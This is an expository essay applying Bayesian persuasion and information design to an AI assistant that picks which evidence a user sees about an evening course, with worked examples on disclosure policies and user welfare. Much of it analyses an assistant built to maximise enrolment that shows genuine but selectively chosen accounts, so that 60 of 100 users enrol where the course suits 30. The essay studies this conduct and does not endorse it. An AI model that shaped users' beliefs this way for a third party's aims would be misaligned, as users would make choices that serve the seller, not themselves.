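# Bayesian persuasion and what an AI assistant should show a person who is still forming preferences

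## The person, the assistant and the evidence

Bayesian persuasion is the part of economic theory that deals with how one party can influence another by choosing what evidence the other will see. The second party knows this, reasons correctly from what it sees, and makes a decision that matters to both. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the subject its name and standard form, with prosecutors, lobbyists and salespeople as the first applications. Economists call the wider field information design. An AI assistant that knows more than its user is in much the same position as a prosecutor, because it has to choose what to show. The choice is odd when users do not yet know what they like, because the evidence is then partly about themselves.

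### An evening course

A person is deciding whether to sign up for a demanding evening course in statistics. They have never studied anything like it, and they put the chance that it would suit them at 0.3. The right choice (taking a course that suits them, or skipping one that does not) is worth 1 to them, and the wrong choice is worth 0. Their assistant has seen what they read, finish and abandon. It can predict whether the course would suit them, and it decides what to show them.

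The *state* is the unknown fact that determines which action is best, in this case whether the course would suit the person. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the person assigns to the states before seeing any evidence (0.3 and 0.7), and the *posterior* is the set they assign afterwards. The *action* is to enrol or to skip. A *disclosure policy*, which economists call a signal or an information structure, is a rule that sets the probability of each message in each state. A message can be anything from a sample lecture to a single sentence. *Silence* is the policy that reveals nothing, and *full disclosure* is the policy that reveals the state.

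The person and the assistant also each have a utility function. The person's, u(a, ω), gives their payoff, here always 1 or 0, from action a in state ω. The assistant's, v(a, ω), may differ from the person's. If the assistant's only goal is the person's good, v equals u. If the course's seller built the assistant, v might be 1 whenever the person enrols, whatever they turn out to think of statistics.

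Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both sides start from the same prior. This assumption can hold even for an assistant that can predict the answer, because the assistant settles on a policy before looking at its prediction, then sends the message the policy assigns to that prediction. The numbers in the course example also come from Kamenica and Gentzkow. In their version, a prosecutor chooses the investigation, and a judge who thinks the defendant guilty with probability 0.3 must convict or acquit.

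Suppose the assistant has a stock of genuine accounts by former students and will show the person one of them. It picks a favourable account with probability 0.8 if the course would suit the person and 0.2 if it would not.

| Message | Chance if the course suits | Chance if it does not | Overall chance | Posterior that it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable account | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
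| Unfavourable account | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

The overall chance of a favourable account is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after seeing one is the share of that chance that comes from the good state, 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. This person does best to enrol whenever the probability of the good state is above one half, so they enrol. After an unfavourable account the posterior is 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10, and they skip. These posteriors depend on the assistant's rule for choosing which account to show, not on the account alone. If the rule were to show everybody a favourable account, a careful reader who saw the same account would stay at 0.3.

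The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is again 0.3. *Bayes plausibility* is the requirement that posteriors averaged over all messages equal the prior, and Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that it is the only limit that correct reasoning places on the assistant. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some disclosure policy produces it. An assistant with aims of its own can choose any of these policies, and the one that best serves those aims often falls between silence and full disclosure.

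### Tastes to discover and tastes in the making

Most economic models assume that people know what they like, and research on AI assistance has tended to assume it too. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for example, the human knows their own preference in every round and the assistant has to infer it from their actions. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. Its human repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and learns by trying them. A robot sees which options the human requests, but not how much they enjoy them, and can overrule a request. If the robot treats early requests as settled taste, it can lock the pair into an inferior option permanently, whereas a robot that models the human as a learner starts by getting them to try different options. The course example goes further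 because the assistant knows more about the person's taste than the person does.

"Still forming preferences" can mean either discovering a preference or acquiring a taste, and only one of these fits the model. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) draw this distinction.

In discovery, the taste already exists and the person is finding out what it is. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, models uncertainty about one's own taste as uncertainty over a subjective state that nobody can observe directly, and consumption reveals how much one likes a thing. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, some tastes stay hidden for good because trying something new has an opportunity cost, and learning is less likely for goods that are expensive, that people must buy in large quantities, or that they judge unfavourably at the outset. An evening course meets all three conditions for someone who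 starts at 0.3, so without the assistant's evidence this person would probably never find out whether they like it.

The state can be a taste of this sort. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, the state is the match between a customer's taste and a firm's product, and the firm chooses what sort of test drive or trial version to offer. They remark that a shared prior is natural here, because the question is how well the product fits one particular customer rather than how good it is on average.

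In the other case, the conversation creates or changes the person's taste. Behavioural research gives reasons to take this possibility seriously. Slovic's *The construction of preference* reviews two decades of findings that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, so equivalent questions produce different rankings of the same options. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, write that researchers commonly take a middle position, that consumers construct preferences when they are newcomers.

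The state must be a fact with its own probability before any message arrives, so it cannot be a taste that the messages create. If an hour of the assistant's enthusiasm raises the chance that a course will suit the person from 0.3 to 0.5, correct posteriors average 0.5 rather than the prior of 0.3, and Bayes plausibility fails. The person's utility function is also no longer fixed, since what they gain from enrolling depends on what the assistant told them. Kamenica and Gentzkow exclude such cases at the start by assuming that the sender cannot affect the receiver's payoffs in any way.

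So the model covers discovery, and it also covers some tastes that change. If the person would come to love statistics by week eight, no matter who had talked them into taking the course, then it was true from the beginning that they would be glad of it, and that fact can serve as the state. The model excludes only tastes that depend on the assistant's own messages. It is hard to say how many real conversations this rules out, but Hoeffler and Ariely's middle position is a slight concern here, since newcomers are the people most likely to ask an assistant for advice.

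### When more information cannot hurt

Someone who believes the course will suit them with probability p, and who chooses sensibly, is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) uses the same payoffs as a standard example. Plotted against p, the expected payoff is a V that falls from 1 at p = 0 to one half at p = 0.5, then rises back to 1 at p = 1. With no evidence, the person at 0.3 skips the course and gains 0.7 on average. With the students' accounts, they gain 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.90, which is 0.80. A favourable account leaves them less sure of their choice than they were before (0.63 against 0.7), but their average payoff across the two messages is still higher than with no evidence.

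The V shape is an example of a result that holds for any payoffs. For any one action, expected payoff is a straight line in the belief, and a person who picks the best action is always on the highest line. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, so spreading beliefs out around their average either raises the expected payoff or leaves it unchanged.

David Blackwell turned this into a ranking of evidence in papers of 1951 and 1953. One source of evidence is a *garbling* of another if somebody could produce it from the other by adding noise, without knowing anything more about the state. By Blackwell's theorem, which Tamuz sets out, one source is worth at least as much as another in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. For example, if a fault in the assistant's display swaps favourable and unfavourable accounts a quarter of the time, the account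 matches the state with probability 0.65 instead of 0.8. A favourable account then raises the person's belief only to 0.44, so they skip the course whatever they see, and their gain returns to 0.7, its value without evidence. Silence is a garbling of every source, so any evidence is worth at least as much as none. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) explain that a person can ignore information that does not improve the decision.

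The result requires four conditions: the person (1) updates their beliefs correctly, (2) has consistent aims, so that when they act they still want what they wanted earlier, (3) processes information without effort, and (4) faces nobody else who reacts to what the person knows.

A person who updates badly can make worse decisions with more information. With the faulty display, a person who has not heard about the fault reads a favourable account as 0.63 when it is worth 0.44, and enrols. They are right 65 percent of the time if they follow the accounts, but would be right 70 percent of the time if they ignored them. Several established models of faulty updating have this property. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) lists among them models of confirmation bias and Edwards's "conservative Bayesians" of 1968, who may strictly prefer less information to more. Guo and Spiess (2026), in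 *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study a subtler mistake. Their naive reader takes each fact on the screen at face value and ignores why the algorithm picked it. For this reader, the best algorithm sometimes leaves out a true fact because it would mislead more than it helped, even though the algorithm and the reader have the same objective in the model.

A person's aims can be inconsistent over time. Someone with *present bias*, who gives the present extra weight relative to all later dates, may want to finish the course when asked in September but want to stop when October comes. Learning then that the second month is dull could lead them to quit, which in September they would have wanted to prevent.

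The effort of gathering information is a less obvious source of trouble, particularly if the assistant's advice takes no effort to obtain. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) model a decision maker who receives such advice first and can then put effort into gathering more information. They score the quality of the final decision without subtracting the effort. In one example, a clinician considers a treatment worth 1 in low-risk patients, 3 in severe cases and −3 where it is contraindicated, with prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Without AI advice, the clinician investigates before deciding. Advice can make the clinician confident enough to skip tests that would have been valuable, and decisions get worse on average. This can happen with three states, but Chen and colleagues proved that it cannot happen with two, whatever the payoffs and under a broad class of assumptions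 about effort, so the simple form of the course example does not have this problem.

The remaining problem is that other people may react to what the person learns. Blackwell's theorem concerns one decision maker in a game against nature, as *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out, and with several players a better-informed one can lose. For example, a seller who finds out that the person now knows they would love the course can raise the fee. The assistant's evidence cannot hurt the person in this way, whatever its motives, because they face an ordinary decision problem once its policy is in place, even though the assistant designed that policy around their prior. But what the person learned before the conversation can hurt them. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) contains games in which a receiver who does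 some research first ends up strictly worse off. The receiver's beliefs shape the communication that follows, and the receiver can lose more from the change in communication than they gained from the research.

### Commitment, verifiable statements and cheap talk

The policy that shows students' accounts with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 requires *commitment*, meaning that the assistant fixes its disclosure policy in advance, the person knows the policy, and the assistant cannot depart from it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this a strong assumption and give examples where it roughly holds, such as drug trials that researchers must register before enrolling anyone, or a school's grading policy.

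Under *verifiable disclosure*, the assistant makes no such promise. Everything it says must be true, but it can omit what it likes, as in the models that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. A wary reader can treat every omission as bad news, and Brocas and Carrillo (2005) explain in *A Theory of Influence* how this can leave the informed side with nothing to gain from hiding what it knows.

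*Cheap talk* is communication that does not itself affect the speaker's payoff and that the listener cannot check, so the assistant may lie. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel (1982), the listener believes a statement only to the extent that the speaker's interests make it believable.

An assistant that says "Most former students like you enjoyed it" may be following a published rule, choosing a true statistic over a dozen less flattering ones, or making a claim the person can't check. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit to such a rule gains at least as much as in any other communication game between the same two parties, so their results put an upper limit on what an assistant without commitment could achieve.

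### Origins

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the mathematics of Bayesian persuasion between 1966 and 1968, before it had that name, in reports that the US Disarmament Agency had prompted. According to Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, they worried that a government that acts on secret information also reveals it, which could be disastrous over a long contest. They studied repeated games in which one side knows the state and its early moves work as signals to the other. Forges distinguishes this from persuasion because Aumann and Maschler's informed player knows the state from the start and needs a reason to stick to any signalling plan, whereas a persuader commits to a plan before knowing the state. Forges disputes Kamenica and Gentzkow's claim that the older model implicitly allows for commitment.

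*Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007) removes private knowledge from the model. In the working paper behind the article, everything a leader learns becomes public at once. The leader's only power is to decide when to stop gathering information, like a committee chair who calls the vote while the discussion is going the chair's way. The others can infer nothing from the decision to stop, because the leader knows no more than they do.

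Rayo and Segal (2010), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, studied a problem closer to that of a commercial assistant. Their sender is, for example, an advertising platform that commits to a rule for describing adverts to users. Users do best when the platform reveals how relevant each advert is, but the platform usually earns more by giving the same description to a profitable advert and a more relevant one, so that users click on both. Rayo and Segal obtained their sharpest results for receivers who either accept or reject, with outside options drawn from a uniform distribution. A year later, Kamenica and Gentzkow replaced such special assumptions with a model that allows any prior and almost any preferences on either side. They recast the sender's problem as a choice of which posteriors to produce and how often.

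## How a sender chooses evidence to move a decision

### Choosing posteriors instead of messages

Kamenica and Gentzkow's method works because the message affects the person's action only through their posterior belief. If a testimonial and a statistic both leave the person with a posterior of 0.5, they lead to the same choice, and the assistant gains equally from either. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) describes a signal as an abstract object whose only meaning is the belief it produces. The assistant can therefore choose a list of posteriors, with a frequency for each, rather than wording.

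A sender can turn any list that satisfies Bayes plausibility back into a disclosure policy. The chance of sending a message in a given state is the message's planned frequency times the posterior it should give to that state, divided by the state's prior. In the students' case, a favourable account has frequency 0.38 and posterior 0.63, and the prior is 0.3, so the chance is 0.38 × 0.63 / 0.3, which is about the original 0.8.

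The assistant's expected payoff is also a function of the posterior. At posterior p, the person takes the action that is best for them, and v̂(p) is the assistant's expected payoff from that action if the state has probability p. If two actions are equally good for the person, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the person takes the one the assistant prefers, which guarantees that a best policy exists. For an assistant that gets 1 from enrolment and 0 otherwise, v̂ is 0 for any posterior below one half and 1 from one half upwards. A policy's value is the average of v̂ over the posteriors it produces, so the assistant tries to spread the prior out in the way that maximizes this average.

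### Concave closure

The *concave closure* of a function is the lowest concave function that is nowhere below it. With two states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, so one can draw v̂ as a graph. Its concave closure has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. If a straight line joins two points on the graph, one on each side of the prior, the line's height at the prior is the assistant's payoff from a policy with those two posteriors, because Bayes plausibility fixes how often each posterior occurs. The concave closure at the prior is the greatest height that any such line, or the graph itself, reaches there.

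The best payoff the assistant can get is the value of the concave closure at the prior, so it can gain from persuasion exactly when the closure is above the graph there. The same is true with more states, but flat surfaces replace the lines and the picture soon becomes impossible to draw.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge has the same prior (0.3) and payoffs as the person choosing a course. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and she convicts 30 percent of the time if an investigation reveals for certain whether the defendant is guilty.

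The prosecutor's payoff is the step just described. Its concave closure rises linearly from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.5 and then stays flat, so its value at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. This value lies on the line joining the posteriors 0 and 0.5. For these to average 0.3, the posterior must be 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and 0 in the other 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, the investigation labels a guilty defendant "guilty" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1, and an innocent one "guilty" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 3/7. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to get convictions.

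No other investigation does better, because the prosecutor's payoff at any posterior p is at most 2p and the posteriors average 0.3, so the payoff averages at most 0.6. *The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) turns this argument into a general method. It assigns each state a number (here 0 for innocence and 2 for guilt) so that the expected number at every posterior is at least the sender's payoff there. The expected number at the prior is then an upper bound on the sender's average payoff under any policy, and the lowest such bound equals the concave closure at the prior.

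The exact figure of 0.6 assumes that the judge convicts when she is indifferent. If she needs slightly better than even odds of guilt to convict, the prosecutor must label slightly fewer innocent people guilty. Dughmi and Xu use this version, with a prior probability of guilt of one third. Their prosecutor labels just under half of innocent defendants guilty and wins just under two thirds of all cases.

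### An assistant that wants enrolment

In the course example, the same policy is best for an assistant that wants enrolment. It shows a favourable account to everybody the course would suit and to three in seven of the people it would not. Out of 100 people who start at 0.3, the policy produces:

| | Favourable account | Unfavourable account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course suits | 30 | 0 | 30 |
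| Course does not suit | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Posterior that it suits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 on average |
| Action | Enrol | Skip | |

Sixty people enrol, compared with 38 under the accounts policy from the previous section (0.8 and 0.2). Thirty would enrol under full disclosure, and none would if the sender stayed silent.

Every account is genuine. The course suits 30 of the 60 people who see a favourable account, so each of them correctly concludes that it has a one-half chance of suiting them. The average belief across all 100 people is still 0.3, so they are not misled on average, but they also do no better than if they had seen no accounts. All this assumes that they know the rule, and an assistant may have trouble convincing them of it.

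The policy works because the person would skip the course at 0.3 anyway. Bad news that lowers some people's belief to 0 therefore loses the assistant no enrolments, and it allows good news to raise other people's belief to 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender gains from persuasion if there is some information it would want to share and the receiver, at the prior, clearly prefers one action, so that a small change of belief would not alter the choice. If there is no information the sender would want to share, it cannot gain from persuasion. For example, a person who started at 0.6 would enrol anyway, so this assistant would do best to tell them nothing.

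The fraction 3/7 depends on the stakes as well as the prior. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) gives a formula for a buyer who pays c for an item worth v if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If items are good with probability p, a seller can recommend up to a fraction p/(1 − p) × (v/c − 1) of the bad ones before a Bayesian buyer stops following the recommendations. This limit is 3/7 when p = 0.3 and v = 2c. For a buyer with the same stakes but a prior of 0.1, it is only 1/9.

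### Certainty and indifference

The assistant can get more people to enrol than the 0.8 and 0.2 policy does in two ways. First, it can show a favourable account to everyone the course would suit, including the fifth who currently see an unfavourable one and skip it. This raises enrolment from 38 to 44 in 100 and gives a favourable account a posterior of 0.68. Second, because a person needs a posterior of only 0.5 to enrol, the assistant can show a favourable account to more people whom the course would not suit, until the posterior falls to 0.5 and enrolment reaches 60 in 100.

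Each correction corresponds to a general property of optimal policies. Suppose one action is worse for the sender than every other action in every state, as skipping is here. If a message in an optimal policy leads the receiver to take this action, the receiver is certain that it is right for them. Otherwise the sender could do better by moving the doubtful cases to a different message.

The other property is that, if the sender gains from persuasion and the receiver has finitely many actions, the receiver is indifferent between two actions at any *interior* posterior (one that gives every state some probability) that an optimal policy produces. The receiver is also indifferent at a posterior that leads to an action the sender cannot improve on. Kamenica and Gentzkow also rule out certain exact ties in the sender's payoff. This condition is mild because a slight change to the payoffs removes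 such ties.

A person can be certain which action to take without being certain about the state. In another of their examples, a product's fit with the buyer's taste can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the buyer compares it with an outside option. Suppose that every degree of fit is equally likely and the outside option is worth 0.7. The seller's best policy is to reveal only whether the fit is above 0.4. Buyers who learn that it is above 0.4 expect a fit of 0.7 on average and are just willing to buy. Those who learn that it is below 0.4 know that they should not buy, even though they do not know their exact fit. Again 60 percent buy, compared with 30 percent under full disclosure. A car salesman who tells some customers that a car is not for them is doing something similar, because his candour makes him more credible to the rest.

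The seller's policy also has the advantage of using no randomness. *Explainable Information Design* points out that optimal policies are often opaque, and that it is unclear how anyone could credibly commit to a random one. A rule that encourages everyone above a published score is much easier to check than one that encourages three in seven of the people below it.

Exact indifference is a less robust result because it requires the assistant to know the person's exact threshold. If the person has private information or tastes that the assistant cannot see, the assistant's expected payoff rises gradually with the posterior instead of jumping at the threshold, and an optimal policy may leave the person with a clear preference.

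### When to tell everything and when to say nothing

The shape of v̂ often determines how much to disclose. If v̂ is convex, a line joining any two points of its graph is never below the graph, so the assistant loses nothing by spreading posteriors as far apart as possible, and full disclosure is optimal. If v̂ is concave, the line is never above the graph, and disclosing nothing is optimal. If v̂ is strictly convex or strictly concave, no other policy does as well.

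For example, suppose the person can buy any share of the lectures in advance, and buys a share equal to their belief that the course will suit them. An assistant whose commission is the square of that share earns 0.09 if it says nothing and 0.3 on average if it discloses everything. If the commission is the square root of the share instead, it earns 0.55 by saying nothing and still averages 0.3 with full disclosure. If the commission is proportional to the share, every policy earns the same on average. An assistant that shares the person's own payoff discloses everything, because the graph of that payoff is the V-shaped one from the previous section, which is convex.

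A step function is neither convex nor concave, and disclosure is then usually partial, with exceptions such as the person who starts at 0.6. Full disclosure can also be optimal when v̂ is not convex. Dworczak and Kolotilin derive the exact condition, which for two states is that v̂ never rises above the straight line joining its two ends. The payoff of the assistant that wants enrolment does not meet this condition, because at p = 0.5 the payoff is 1 and the line's height is only 0.5.

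### Recommendations that the person is willing to follow

An assistant can reduce any policy to a set of recommendations. Suppose that several messages all lead the person to enrol. The assistant could replace each of them with "enrol". Enrolling was the best choice after each of the original messages, so it is still the best choice when the person doesn't know which one they would have seen. The person acts as before in every state, and the assistant never needs more messages than there are actions.

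In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) require such recommendations to satisfy *obedience*, meaning that a person who knows the rule and accounts for what the recommendation reveals can do no better by choosing another action. In the course example, let g be the probability that the assistant recommends enrolling when the course would suit the person, and b the probability that it does so when the course would not. The person is willing to enrol when told to if 0.3g ≥ 0.7b, and willing to skip when told to if 0.7(1 − b) ≥ 0.3(1 − g). The assistant maximises the probability of enrolment, 0.3g + 0.7b, subject to these constraints. It sets g = 1, and the first constraint then allows b to be at most 3/7.

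When there are finitely many states and actions, the sender's problem is a *linear program*. It maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard methods solve it quickly. There is one variable for each pair of a state and a recommended action. The obedience constraints are linear because the overall probability of a recommendation, which Bayes' rule puts in the denominator, appears on both sides of each constraint and cancels.

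The constraints do not depend on the assistant's aims. In the course example, the values of g and b that satisfy them form a triangle whose corners are never recommending enrolment (g = b = 0), full disclosure (g = 1, b = 0) and the persuasive policy (g = 1, b = 3/7). A linear program over a triangle always has a solution at a corner, so one of these three policies is optimal for any assistant whose payoff depends only on the state and on whether the person enrols.

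What the person already knows can shrink the triangle. Suppose a friend's opinion of whether the course would suit them is right 80 percent of the time, and the assistant knows what the friend said. The 38 people in 100 whose friend is encouraging now enrol without further evidence. The assistant can persuade only 12 of the other 62, so at most 50 enrol, down from 60. A friend who is right only 60 percent of the time makes no difference, because that opinion alone would never change the person's choice. In Bergemann and Morris's example of a government that wants a firm to invest, the firm's prior information also narrows the government's options only if it is strong enough.

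Recommendations are particularly useful when there are many options. Dughmi and Xu describe a financial adviser and an investor choosing between two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to have low, moderate or high short-term returns, independently of the other. The investor wants high short-term returns, but the adviser cares about long-term returns, which are good only for stocks with moderate short-term returns. The investor picks a moderate stock one third of the time whether the adviser reveals everything or nothing. The adviser does better by recommending the moderate stock when there is exactly one, and one of the two at random otherwise. The investor is willing to follow this advice, and gets a moderate stock five times in nine.

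The linear program can become very large. Ten courses, each with three possible degrees of fit, give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, states and about 590,000 variables. If the courses' fits are independent and have the same distribution, Dughmi and Xu's algorithm finds the optimal policy in time that grows only polynomially with the number of courses. If payoffs are also never negative, an assistant that sends a separate signal about each course gets at least 63 percent of the optimum. If the distributions differ from course to course, computing the optimal payoff exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. But even an assistant that can only draw samples from the prior can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in a reasonable time, provided the person will follow a recommendation that is very slightly worse than their best option.

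## What the person gains from silence, persuasion and full disclosure

An assistant trying to increase enrolment can get 60 people in 100 to take the statistics course while showing them only genuine accounts. The course would suit 30 of the 100. One way to measure the evidence's value to them is to count how many choose correctly under each policy.

| Policy | Enrol | Rightly enrol | Rightly skip | Right choices |
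|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Optimal persuasion | 60 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Under optimal persuasion, the person sees a favourable account with probability 0.6 and then chooses correctly half the time. With probability 0.4 they see an unfavourable account and always choose correctly. Their overall probability of choosing correctly is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, the same as with no evidence. Out of 100 people, 30 miss a course they would have enjoyed under silence, while 30 others take a course that does not suit them under persuasion. The two mistakes have equally bad payoffs in this example.

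The two sides' interests conflict only in part. When the assistant moves from the 0.8 and 0.2 policy to the optimal one, showing a favourable account to everybody the course would suit raises right choices from 80 to 86. The conflict comes from also showing favourable accounts to more of the people the course would not suit, which lowers right choices to 70.

### Why the gain is exactly zero

Evidence benefits a person only if it sometimes leads them to a strictly better action than the one they would have taken without it. This person would skip by default. Skipping is certain to be right after an unfavourable account, and it is as good as enrolling after a favourable one, because the posterior is then exactly one half. A person who ignored the accounts and always skipped would therefore be right just as often. On the V-shaped graph of expected payoffs, the posteriors 0 and 0.5 both lie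 on the left arm, which is a straight line, so spreading beliefs between them doesn't raise the average payoff. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow is in the same position, since she reaches the just verdict 70 percent of the time with or without the prosecutor's investigation.

The person's zero gain does not depend on the example's numbers. Ichihashi (2019), in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, proved that if the receiver has two actions and the sender prefers the same one in every state, the receiver gets the same payoff as with no information. This holds for any number of states and any stakes. If the person did gain, they would strictly prefer to enrol whenever a message favoured it. The assistant could then send that message to a few more people, and everyone who received it would still enrol, so its original policy would not have been optimal.

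A privacy rule that limits what this assistant can find out about its users would not help them either, because they would still get the payoff of silence. The assistant might get less. Such a rule can help users if the two sides agree about some states. In one of Ichihashi's examples, three states are equally likely. Acting is worth 1 to the receiver in the first state and −1 in the other two. It is worth 1 to the sender in the first two states and −1 in the third. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both. A fully informed sender recommends acting in the first two states, so the receiver averages 0 and the sender averages 2/3. If a regulator lets the sender learn only whether the first state holds, the sender can no longer tell the second state from the third, and acting in both would be worth 0 to it on average. It therefore recommends acting only in the first state, and both sides average 1/3.

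### The floor under the person's welfare

A person who knows the policy cannot do worse on average than under silence, because they can always ignore the messages and take the default action. This guarantee does not hold if they are wrong about the policy. Suppose they believe the assistant follows the 0.8 and 0.2 rule, but it actually shows everyone a favourable account. They conclude that enrolling has a 63 percent chance of being right, so they enrol, but they are right only 30 percent of the time.

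In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) proved that the floor also holds for people who under-react to evidence, moving only a fixed fraction of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. If a message is strong enough to move an under-reactor off the default, it gives a correct reasoner an even better reason to move, so the change is justified. Under-reactors err only by staying too close to the default, which leaves them no worse off than silence would. More detailed evidence can still leave them worse off than less detailed evidence, because it may split one strong message into two, one of them too weak to move them. People who over-react, like the reader of the faulty display in the first section, have no such floor.

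A third option can make the person better off than under silence, even when the assistant prefers the same action in every state. In an example from Pan and colleagues, the good state has a probability of 0.1. The person can do nothing, which is worth 0, make a small commitment, which gains 4 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one, or make a large commitment, which gains 54 or loses 51. The sender gets 0, 2 and 10 from these actions, respectively. If the person updates correctly, the sender's best policy produces a posterior of 0.5 one time in five and a posterior of 0 otherwise. At 0.5 the large commitment is worth 1.5 on average, so the person's expected gain is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, compared with 0 under silence and 5.4 under full disclosure.

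The person gains because the sender has to make the large commitment as attractive as the small one, and at the posterior where the two are equally attractive, the small one is better than doing nothing. With only two options, the sender just has to make the commitment as attractive as doing nothing.

In the same example, whether the person benefits from an assistant that knows them better depends on how cautiously they update. If someone moves a fifth of the way to the correct posterior, an assistant that wrongly treats them as a correct reasoner fails to persuade them, and they gain 0. An assistant that allows for their caution gives them stronger evidence, and they gain 1/3. But someone who moves a third of the way gains more from the mistaken assistant, 0.3 compared with 0.25 from the one that allows for their caution.

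### Many guesses at once

People usually bring an assistant more than one question, and the answers are often related. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a case in which the state is a string of n bits. The bits could represent n evening courses, with a 1 for each course that would suit the person and a 0 for each that wouldn't. The person guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. An AI sender sees the whole string, commits to a disclosure policy, and scores a point for each guess of 1, whether or not the guess is right. With n = 1, this is the original course example.

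Let p be the probability that a given bit is 1. Under silence, the person guesses the likelier value of each bit and is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The person's expected score under silence, R₀, is the sum of these probabilities over all n bits. R₀ is at least n/2, and full disclosure gives a score of n. Yachbes and Tardos ask how far above R₀ the person can get when the sender uses a policy that is optimal for itself.

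Their proof begins with a trade-off between the two scores. If a bit is 0, exactly one side scores on it, because a guess of 0 is correct and a guess of 1 is what the sender wants. If a bit is 1, both sides score when the person guesses 1, and neither scores otherwise. The two scores on a bit therefore add up to at most 1 plus the bit's value. Let R and S be the expected scores of the person and the sender, and P the expected number of 1s in the string. Summing over the bits gives

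R + S ≤ n + P.

The sender's score also has a ceiling. The person guesses 1 only if the posterior for that bit is at least one half, so the sender can get a guess of 1 with probability at most min(2p, 1). Let M be the sum of these ceilings. It follows from the definitions that R₀ = n + P − M. For the single course, this is 1 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.7.

Yachbes and Tardos then prove a lower bound on the sender's best score by constructing a policy that works for any prior. The sender draws a second string from the prior, independently of the true one, and shows the person both strings without saying which is true. Unless the strings are identical, the person finds them equally likely. Wherever at least one string has a 1, the posterior for that bit is at least one half, and the person is willing to guess 1. They guess 0 only where both strings have a 0, so the sender gets a guess of 1 with probability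 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². This is always at least halfway from p to the bit's ceiling. For p = 0.3, it is 0.51, and the halfway point is 0.45. The sender's best policy does at least as well as this one, so S is at least (M + P)/2.

Putting this value of S into the trade-off gives

R ≤ n + P − (M + P)/2 = n − (M − P)/2.

Since M − P equals n − R₀, the right-hand side is (n + R₀)/2. This is the midpoint between the person's scores under silence and under full disclosure, so optimal persuasion gives the person at most half of the gain from full disclosure. Because n is at most 2R₀, the person's score under optimal persuasion is at most 3/2 times their score under silence.

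The ratio of 3/2 is an upper limit on what the person gains. The person is guaranteed only the floor, R₀, and gets exactly that when the bits are independent. In that case, the sender can treat each bit as a separate course and use the persuasive policy from the previous section, recommending 1 every time for a bit with p of at least one half. This raises the sender's score to M, so by the trade-off the person gets at most n + P − M, which equals R₀. The gain is also small when the prior is close to independent. If every string is at least 1 − η times as probable as it would be with independent bits, the person gains at most ηn, which is half a correct guess for ten courses and η = 0.05.

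When the bits depend on one another, evidence about one can give away others, and the sender may be unable to keep them all in doubt. The person's gain can never exceed the amount by which the sender falls short of M. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six bits in which only six strings are possible:

| String | Probability |
|---|---|
| 010111 | 0.3 |
| 001000 | 0.2 |
| 111000 | 0.2 |
| 100110 | 0.1 |
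| 100101 | 0.1 |
| 100011 | 0.1 |

The person expects 3.1 correct guesses under silence, 3.9 under optimal persuasion and 6 under full disclosure. Each of the sender's messages leaves two equally likely strings, such as 100101 and 100110. These agree on the first four bits, so the person gets those four right and has an even chance on each of the last two. The sender scores 5, which is below the ceiling M of 5.8 by the same 0.8 that the person gains over silence.

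The ratio in this example is 39/31, or about 1.26. The true maximum lies between this and 3/2, but Yachbes and Tardos leave open where. When several policies are equally good for the sender, they count the one that is best for the person. Their figures are therefore a best case for the person in this respect, since a real assistant would have no reason to choose that policy over the others.

### An average can hide the losers

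Silence and persuasion both lead to 70 right choices in the course example, but different people make them. Moving from silence to persuasion raises the chance of choosing rightly from 0 to 1 for people the course would suit, and lowers it from 1 to 4/7 for everyone else. *Persuasion and Welfare* (Doval and Smolin, 2023) calls a list of payoffs like this, one for each type of person, a welfare profile, and works out which profiles a disclosure policy can produce.

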